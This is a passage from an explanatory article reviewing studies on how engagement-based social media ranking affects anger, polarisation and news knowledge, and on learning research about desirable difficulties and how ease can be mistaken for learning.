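The reanalysis is descriptive, so it can't establish that agitating tweets caused the gains. A language model classified the tweets as agitating or not. Measured against one researcher's labels for 200 tweets, it scored 0.7 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.

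### The YouTube "rabbit hole"

Some of the best-known evidence against blaming the algorithm concerns YouTube. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers step by step towards political extremism. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an influential 2020 study in which Ribeiro and colleagues traced such paths through the recommendations to the alt-right, a far-right movement.

However, few viewers may follow such a path through recommendations. Milli and colleagues cite later studies, including one by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), which found that users often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from outside YouTube. Subscribers have asked to see a channel's videos, so on this account, much of the audience for extreme videos comes from existing demand, which a different recommendation algorithm would not remove.

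The Twitter data also contain evidence that people sort themselves politically. Efstratiou and colleagues measured how far participants from the same political side saw the same accounts, on a scale where zero means no sorting. Chronological timelines scored 0.15 and ranked timelines scored 0.06. The ranked timelines also had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's out-group, 16% compared with 11%. Twitter's algorithm was therefore not isolating people from the other side, although the tweets it selected may not have shown that side at its best.

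The YouTube findings give good reason to doubt that recommendations are the main route to extreme channels. They are less relevant to the tone of an ordinary feed, which the audit found was affected by ranking even when the accounts each person followed were held constant. Milli and colleagues also point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that a ranked timeline has already shown them. Some deliberate subscriptions may therefore have begun as recommendations.

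### Do users want what the ranking adds?

In the audit, users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Stated preferences therefore matched behaviour for tweets in general but conflicted with it for political tweets. The overall difference in stated preference was tiny compared with the difference in anger.

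These answers are an imperfect measure of what participants would choose on reflection. Participants gave them right after reading each tweet, about twenty times in a row, and some may have been tired or reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used people's general values to study what they would choose on reflection. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, security and caring for others. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The values in these posts tended to match the person's own (average correlation 0.30). But the values that made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed correlated slightly negatively with the person's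 own (average correlation −0.15). Every post in this comparison came from a followed account, so the mismatch can't be explained by posts from accounts people didn't follow.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that ran slightly against their values. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes a study by Mochon and Schwartz that found similar behaviour. Many comments on Kamala Harris's X account appeared to come from political opponents, who probably had no wish to follow her. If an algorithm treats every reply as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts like the ones they argue with.

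Nobody has yet tested this loop directly. Epstein and colleagues examined only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. X has since reduced the weight it gives replies, which should weaken the loop if it exists.

### A timeline built from users' answers

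Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a timeline ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This part was exploratory, unlike the main comparison, which followed a plan registered in advance.

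Tweets in the new timeline expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement-ranked timeline. They were also less partisan and expressed less out-group animosity. Nearly all of these political reductions came from removing tweets by the reader's out-group and attacks on the reader's in-group. Readers seem to have chosen to keep attacks on the out-group, which remained about as common as before. Their views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

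This contrasts with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. They found that engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues infer that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, while other kinds of favouritism may be more automatic. If they are right, asking people to reflect will not remove political bias from a feed.

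Civil tweets from the out-group may have been scarce, because the pool of tweets was small and engagement ranking had already selected about half of it. Many tweets also tied, because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, the timeline became much less hostile without shifting towards the reader's own side.

A later study was more encouraging about political variety. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did, but included about as much material from across the political spectrum, mostly from credible sources. Participants also said they wanted to see different political perspectives. Arranging a whole feed may encourage people to think about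 balance in a way that judging one tweet at a time does not.

### Are people better off without hostile posts?

In their survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts again. There was some evidence that participants wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They wanted no more for a merely profane post than for a milder version, and they found the profane post more entertaining. "Toxic" is therefore too broad a category to support a general claim about what people would reject. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues concluded in the abstract of their 2025 draft that engagement and welfare do not necessarily align, but the abstract of their May 2026 revision no longer mentions welfare.

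Two members of the same team then ran a new experiment with other researchers and found that hiding toxic posts can harm mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, some during the 2024 US election campaign and others outside it. Among people whose browser hid toxic posts, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. This time, one comparison group lost a matching share of posts at random, and their mental health did not change, so disruption of the feed can't account for the result.

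The most likely explanation is loneliness, which also increased. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers rather than from large accounts and organisations, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the user's own side. The filter seems to have removed both rudeness and part of the conversation among people the user knew or identified with.

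This result comes from a single working paper, and it fits poorly with experiments in which people who gave up Facebook altogether felt somewhat better. But it is compatible with the Twitter audit, because someone can sincerely not want to read a cousin's angry posts about an election and still feel more alone when those posts disappear. A platform that ranked posts by what users say they want would still be relying on a proxy for what is good for them.

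## What changes when a feed is ranked for something else?

An audit can compare what two rankings would show someone, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, but it can't show what that person would think after weeks with a different ranking, or whether they would still open the app. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different rankings, then measure what they know and believe and how much they use the platform.

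The crudest change is to a chronological feed, which predicts nothing about the reader.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms than people who kept the default feed. Users with the chronological feed also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

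After three months, participants' political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) had not changed significantly. Engagement ranking had kept people on the platforms for longer, but there was no sign that they learned anything about politics in the extra time.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. That did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's page for a podcast episode with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. But Guess and colleagues reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) that participants' knowledge of the news fell.

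Researchers disagree about how to interpret the null results on attitudes, because Meta had emergency measures in place around the election. If those measures held back unreliable or inflammatory posts, the default feed was milder than usual, and the comparison would understate the effect of Meta's normal ranking. The same problem can affect other studies, because platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers. Working with the platform also raises concerns about independence.

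### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The study could therefore test both switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and switching it off for people who were used to it.

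Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant, and left opinions almost unchanged. Neither change altered affective polarisation.

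Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the second null result, from switching the algorithm off. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists. Some users followed those activists, and posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed off it. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't observe. A small sample can't explain the result, because the switching-off experiment had about three times as many participants as the switching-on one.

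If this explanation is right, switching an algorithm off for a few months shows whether its effects wear off, not whether it had any. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off, so its null result on attitudes is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it first appears.

The study measured opinions but did not test knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a change of opinion came from learning something or from being misled. It found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from entertainment accounts appeared 21% more often.

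### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the topics, sources and tone. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's exposure to only one kind of post. In the summer before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising, and they made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

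After three days of normal use, the extension reranked the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed polarising posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment with different participants, it added polarising posts, so people saw 23% more of them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had led the team to avoid removing any posts.

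Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but the confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result). In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer of these posts, but this difference had disappeared by the time they were surveyed after the experiment.

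The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but the experiment was too small to show that X could make this change without losing engagement. In the group that saw fewer polarising posts, people reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. If those differences were real, they would be falls of 38% and 16%, large enough to matter to a platform. A week is also too short to show whether people would gradually leave. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

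### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a later and much larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two themselves and selected the other three through a competition judged by researchers. They had to approach more than 250,000 people to find enough who used social media on a desktop computer and would install an extension. The final sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

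The first ranking, Uprank Bridging, put "bridging" posts and comments higher. Software classifiers scored each post from 0 to 1 on six qualities, namely reasoning, personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranking used the average. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted two penalties:

$$\text{score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

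Here "persuasion" combines fearmongering, stereotyping and expressions of blame or outrage, and "toxicity" combines rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on identity. This is a weighted sum, like X's, but its terms describe the post instead of the reader's likely reaction. Suppose the earlier explainer on interest rates scores 0.4 for bridging and zero on both penalties, for a total of 0.4. The political taunt scores 0.1 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.8 for toxicity, for a total of 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.6. The taunt now ranks below the explainer, however many people would have replied to it. The platform's algorithm still decided which 50 or so posts were available to rank.

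The three competition winners also brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict expectations about one side or the other, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions.
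- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings and a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user had been viewing. They could make up at most 15% of a user's posts.

The table gives the main results compared with a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The first three columns are in standard deviations, and the last three in minutes of active use per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

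| Ranking | Polarisation | News knowledge | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.028 | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
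| Add News | −0.044† | −0.089 | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.024 | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarisation fell slightly. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the average gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other side was about 40 points. The new rankings narrowed it by 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The overall effect was also smaller, and not significant, among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment. Still, all five estimates point in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to that in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. General trust in other people rose a little. Support for political violence, empathy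 with the other side and well-being did not change significantly.

### Did people use the platforms less?

On desktop, participants spent an average of about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Relative to those averages, time spent in the pooled results fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Changes of that size would matter to any of these companies.

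The increase on X is surprising. If a company has tuned its ranking to maximise the time people spend, any change by outsiders should reduce that time, as it did on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's. X, at least, may have had room to improve both.

The pooled figures need some care because they are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two bridging rankings combined, and Stray and colleagues do not explain why. A simple average of the five rankings would give an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute a day. There is therefore good evidence that Challenging Stereotypes and the ranking that also penalised toxic posts increased time on X, but not that prosocial ranking does so in general.

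Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people liked the result. For each platform, participants reported whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something, or seen something bad for the world. Their combined answers became slightly less positive. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. News is often unpleasant to read, and the inserted posts may have displaced ones that people valued.

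Add News had one of the two clearest effects on polarisation and the worst effect on reported experience, so a company that judged it by user satisfaction would have dropped it.

### Why the null result on knowledge matters

Add News gave people reliable reporting on subjects they were already looking at, but it did not measurably increase their knowledge. Its designers had expected an increase, and of all the changes in these experiments it looks the most likely to improve understanding. The estimated effect was slightly negative, at −0.089 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to +0.04, so the data are hard to reconcile with more than a very small benefit on this test.

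The test showed participants five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and asked which events had happened. One false headline reported that Luigi Mangione had pleaded guilty to state murder and terror charges, and a true one reported that an Azerbaijan Airlines plane had crashed far off course. Recognising a headline is easier than explaining or applying something, so if the new rankings didn't improve even recognition, they seem unlikely to have improved understanding.

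The experiment could have missed a real benefit for several reasons. The headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which people could easily have seen elsewhere. The inserted posts matched each user's existing interests, so someone who mostly looked at sports posts may have received sports news. People may also have scrolled past the posts without opening the articles. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the last would suggest that changing what appears in a feed may not be enough to inform people.

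Less reassuringly, the five rankings together lowered news knowledge by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who did not identify with or lean towards the Democrats, a statistically significant fall. Democrats' scores rose by about 0.05, which was not significant. The supplement contains two dozen comparisons of this kind, so the fall could be due to chance, but it deserves a follow-up.

In the chronological-feed experiment of 2020 and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people saw a substantially different feed for months and knew about as much as before. In the experiment that removed reshared posts, people ended up knowing less. Changing a feed can therefore reduce what people know, but no change in these three experiments clearly increased it. The five rankings aimed at civility, surprise, agreement across party lines or the reliability of the source, and none used a prediction of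 what readers would learn. These aims are also proxies, because readers may remember nothing from a post that is kind, well sourced and popular with both parties.

### Signals that platforms already use

Platforms themselves have experimented with signals other than engagement. The most familiar is the quality survey, in which a platform asks a sample of users whether a particular post was worth their time. The platform can then train a model to predict those answers for posts nobody has rated, and add the prediction to the ranking formula.

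Another approach keeps the engagement data but takes into account who is reacting. X's Community Notes feature, in which users write corrections to misleading posts, favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful. Stray and colleagues borrow this idea for their Diverse Approval ranking, and cite a leaked document showing that Meta had used the same idea to rank comments.

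For the effects of such signals, they draw on *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, a 2025 review of industry experience by Cunningham and colleagues. One lesson they take from it is that ranking changes affect people's reports of recent experiences on a platform more readily than their broader attitudes. Their own results fit this pattern, since reported experience changed while well-being did not.

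They also cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust fully to a change in ranking. A short test of a quality signal can therefore be misleading. Suppose a new ranking removes posts that people click on and then regret. Clicks would fall in the first week, but any increase in return visits would build up slowly as people learned that the feed had improved. A two-week A/B test would detect the fall in clicks but miss the later increase in return visits. A short test could also overstate a benefit, if users enjoy a novelty at first and then lose interest. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for long enough to capture most of this adjustment, so its figures on use are more informative than those from a one-week study, although they are averages and don't show how the effect developed.

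### What the experiments left unchanged

Both browser-extension studies altered feeds only on desktop computers. In the larger one, participants spent around ten minutes a day on the three platforms through the altered browser, while about half of them reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Most of their scrolling probably took place in phone apps, which the researchers couldn't alter. One would expect such limited exposure to have small effects, whether beneficial or harmful, and a platform that changed its ranking everywhere might produce larger ones.

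The participants' friends also kept their normal feeds. If everyone's feed changed, people would repost different things, and those reposts would change what others saw. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) explored these effects in a simulation fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. In the model, a chronological feed slightly reduced the number of retweets, spread people's attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different political camps overlap more. An experiment that measures each person's attitudes separately would miss the increased overlap, so the null results from 2020 don't rule it out.

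Pisani and colleagues then searched for a ranking that would improve engagement, diversity and overlap together. They found one, but its gains in diversity and overlap were only about a tenth of those from the chronological feed. This suggests a sharper trade-off than the results on X do, though the model includes only retweets and makes audiences look somewhat more divided than they are.

The simulation takes what politicians and news outlets posted as given, and the field experiments didn't change their incentives either. Stray and colleagues expect that if platforms rewarded constructive posts, prominent accounts would write more of them, which would make the full effect larger than the one they measured. The full effect could also be smaller. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, creators invest in whatever raises their score. Creators can game a classifier that rewards compassion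 and personal stories, just as they can game a formula that rewards replies. For example, a political campaign could open each attack with a moving story about a voter.

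## When does friction help people learn?

In the feed experiments, researchers changed which posts people saw, but people could still scroll past them all. Psychologists who study memory have found that people often learn more from having to do something with material than from seeing it again. Some of the friction that a company removes to increase engagement is therefore useful for learning.

### Access and effort

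Suppose the student who wants to know why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise has only a textbook and a teacher. She hunts for the right chapter, waits two days for the teacher to be free, and then doesn't ask because she is afraid the question is stupid. This friction keeps her from the material, and she learns nothing about bonds while it lasts.

Once she has the explanation, she can put effort into the material itself. She can work out what a particular bond would sell for, explain the rule to a friend, or try to recall it the next morning.

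A chatbot can spare her both the obstacles and the effort. It can answer at midnight, with nobody there to judge the question. It can also calculate the bond's price, write the explanation, and repeat it whenever she forgets. All of this would probably feel convenient to her, but only the easier access clearly helps her understand.

Whether friction helps depends on what a person is trying to learn. Searching an archive is an obstacle for someone who needs a single date, but it is part of the skill a trainee historian is learning.

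### Why performance during practice can mislead

Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain that such difficulties help because they prompt the encoding and retrieval that learning depends on. Encoding means storing something in memory, and retrieval means getting it back out. A desirable difficulty lowers performance during practice but improves later retention in memory or transfer, the use of what someone has learned in a new situation. They give four main examples:

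- retrieval practice, or testing yourself instead of rereading
- spacing study sessions out instead of cramming them together
- interleaving, or mixing several kinds of problem in one session instead of practising one kind at a time
- varying the conditions of practice.

In one experiment, eight-year-olds practised throwing beanbags at a target on the floor. Half always threw from three feet, and the others threw from shorter and longer distances. On a later test at three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance did better.

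Bjork and Bjork explain such results by separating performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, the lasting change the teacher wants. In their theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and performance depends entirely on it. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to other knowledge, and greater storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning.

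Bjork and Bjork (2020) argue in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* that the higher the retrieval strength at the moment of study, the smaller the gain in storage strength. If the student rereads the explanation of bond prices after five minutes, it is still fresh, and the second reading adds little. If she tries to recall it on Friday, when she has half forgotten it, she will recall it less well but gain more. Researchers can't observe storage strength directly and have to infer it from how much people remember later, so a test at the end of a lesson can't measure it.

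### Rereading and self-testing

The best-known demonstration is *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In its first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. They took the final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

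After five minutes, students recalled 81% of a passage they had reread and 75% of one they had tested themselves on. After two days, they recalled less of the reread passage (54%) than of the self-tested one (68%). After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%.

A second experiment, with 180 students, compared more extreme versions. Before the final test, students also predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week.

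| What students did | Times they read the passage | Predicted memory | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading periods, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading period, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of self-testing, because each test lasted ten minutes and each reading period five. The group with three tests spent 35 minutes on the passage, while the group that only read spent 20. The first experiment gave both methods equal time, so its gap of 14 percentage points is the fairer estimate. Both experiments measured recall of passages of under 300 words, and recall is only the simplest part of understanding a subject.

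Self-testing can produce better results than rereading even at first. In an experiment in *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, people who practised retrieval answered 57% of questions correctly after five minutes, compared with 31% for those who reread. A week later, the scores were 59% and 41%.

### Learning more and feeling it less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, looked for the same mismatch in a real course. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard into two groups for two special classes. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture from an experienced instructor, who solved problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. The other group first tried the same problems in small teams, with an instructor's help, and then saw the same solutions. The groups swapped methods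 for the second class.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a multiple-choice test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, roughly enough to lift an average student above two-thirds of those who had heard the lecture. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower, and they were more inclined to want all their physics courses taught as lectures.

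In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think that beginners, who can't easily judge their own knowledge, take a smooth explanation as a sign that they are learning. They cite an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or mumbled and avoided eye contact. Students who watched the mumbling lecturer expected to remember less but remembered just as much. The poor delivery didn't help them either, presumably because it made the lecture harder to follow without making anyone think harder about its content.

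Students took the Harvard test straight after class, so the results show that people can misjudge what they have learned even before they have had time to forget it. The test can't show whether the active classes led to more lasting learning.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment at Baylor College of Medicine, which compared lectures with team discussion of clinical cases among 146 second-year students. It used nearly the same survey as the Harvard study. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. They also raised students' feeling of learning by 0.56 standard deviations, whereas the active classes at Harvard had lowered it by the same amount.

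The medical students had already spent a year doing some of their coursework in teams. They also had only a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer, whereas the Harvard students struggled with problems they didn't know how to solve. Either difference might explain the contrast, but neither experiment tested these explanations. At a minimum, the contrast shows that teaching can be effective without feeling ineffective.

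### How large are the gains?

*Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites three meta-analyses of retrieval practice, each of which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Two found average gains of 0.50 and 0.61 standard deviations, and the third found a gain of 0.40 when people had to transfer what they had learned.

Classroom results are more relevant here than laboratory results. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 studies with 48,478 students. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) included only primary and secondary schools and excluded studies that changed anything important besides the number of tests. Mawson and Kang reviewed classroom studies of spacing, and *Similarity matters* (2019) pooled 59 studies of interleaving.

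| Technique | Source | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval practice in classrooms | Yang and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Practice tests in schools, comparing different pupils | Dietrichson and colleagues | 0.22 |
| Practice tests in schools, comparing the same pupils with and without tests | Dietrichson and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Spacing in classrooms | Mawson and Kang | 0.54 |
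| Interleaving, all materials | *Similarity matters* | 0.42 |
| Interleaving, paintings | *Similarity matters* | 0.67 |
| Interleaving, mathematics | *Similarity matters* | 0.34 |
| Interleaving, words | *Similarity matters* | −0.39 |

These gains are worthwhile, but smaller than the most quoted results suggest. Bjork and Bjork cite an experiment in which students learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time. That gain is much larger than the average for mathematics.

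Difficulty does not always help people learn. As the last row of the table shows, practising one category at a time worked better than interleaving for lists of words. Interleaving helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, as with painters of similar style, probably because mixing them makes learners notice the differences. The evidence on spacing is also less settled than its average effect suggests. *Retrieval, Distributed, and Interleaved Practice in the Classroom*, a review of 29 articles, found fairly consistent benefits from retrieval practice and interleaving but less consistent ones from spacing.

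### When difficulty does not help

Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable and remain so. In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Bjork (2013) writes that learners should be asked to produce an answer themselves only if their existing knowledge and the cues in front of them equip them to succeed.

The bond problem shows why. Take a bond that will pay $1,050 in a year. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, the bond is worth $1,000 today, and if interest rates rise to 6%, it is worth about $991:

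$$\frac{1{,}050}{1.05} = 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}050}{1.06} \approx 991$$

Working out the second price is useful practice for students who already know how to convert a future payment into today's money. Those who have never done so can only guess, and would learn more from reading the two calculations.

A solution of this kind is a worked example. Novices often learn more from studying solved problems than from trying to solve similar ones themselves, a finding called the worked-example effect. Dietrichson and colleagues relate it to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. A beginner solving $a/b = c$ for $a$ must attend to several symbols and steps together. With practice, this becomes a single familiar step, which leaves room to think about something harder.

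The same exercise can therefore be too hard for one student and too easy for another. As a learner's knowledge grows, worked examples lose their advantage over solving problems and can become worse, because the learner is reading steps she could have worked out herself. Researchers call this the expertise-reversal effect. A tutor that always explains first will hold back students who are ready to try, but making every student try first will fail some beginners.

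The meta-analyses contain some signs of these limits. In exploratory analyses by Dietrichson and colleagues, practice tests seemed less effective for complex material and when the alternative was another active form of learning. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* reports that self-testing helps more when learners retrieve the answers successfully and when they receive feedback. In *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge*, people who looked again at unfamiliar squiggles remembered more on a delayed test than people who practised retrieving them.

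But a failed attempt can still help people learn. Bjork and Bjork cite research in which a test made later study more effective even though the researchers had ensured that learners would answer wrongly. Teachers who use "productive failure" give students a problem they can't yet solve, then teach the solution. The Harvard classes worked similarly. Learners are likely to learn very little from a problem they can't solve if nobody explains it afterwards.

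Low marks alone also don't justify sparing a student the effort. At Baylor, students with lower first-year grades gained about 0.48 standard deviations from the active sessions, compared with 0.05 for the rest. But all the students had a year of medical training, so even the weaker ones probably knew enough to attempt the cases.

Little is known about how much stress friction causes learners. Dietrichson and colleagues planned to analyse test anxiety as well as achievement, but found only one eligible study that measured test anxiety.

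### Which friction is worth keeping?

A practical test is to imagine removing an obstacle and ask what the learner would no longer do. Without a slow search page or a two-day wait for the teacher, the student would do the same thinking about bonds sooner, so those obstacles should be removed. But if the assistant stops asking her to work out a bond's price, she loses practice at something she will later have to do without help. The assistant should keep asking if she has a reasonable chance of succeeding, or if she gets a full explanation after a serious attempt. Otherwise she needs an easier problem or a worked example.

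The answer will change as she learns. Bjork and Bjork recommend adaptive schedules, which set the difficulty according to a learner's past successes. For the bond problem, an assistant could show a full solution, then leave out the last step of the next one, and eventually give only the question.

Developers of such an assistant can check these judgments by giving two groups equal time, with the added effort for only one group, and testing both without help a week or more later. Equal time matters because testing users during a session leaves less time for explanation. The results should include people who gave up, since an exercise that drives away half its users may look excellent if only the rest are counted.

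### Would ratings and return visits penalise better teaching?

If ease feels like learning, users may give higher ratings to the product that takes less effort and return to it more often. A company that trains or selects its product on those signals would then favour the method that teaches less, even if nobody there wanted that. The evidence is much stronger for the effect on ratings than for the effect on return visits.

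The Harvard experiment supports the first step directly. Deslauriers and colleagues warn that student evaluations could favour inferior teaching, and cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez that found no relation between student ratings and learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little group activity. This is only an association, and the courses may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to an activity or a more conventional workshop. Students who did the activity had greater knowledge and confidence, but were not more satisfied. Only 39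 students completed the questionnaire.

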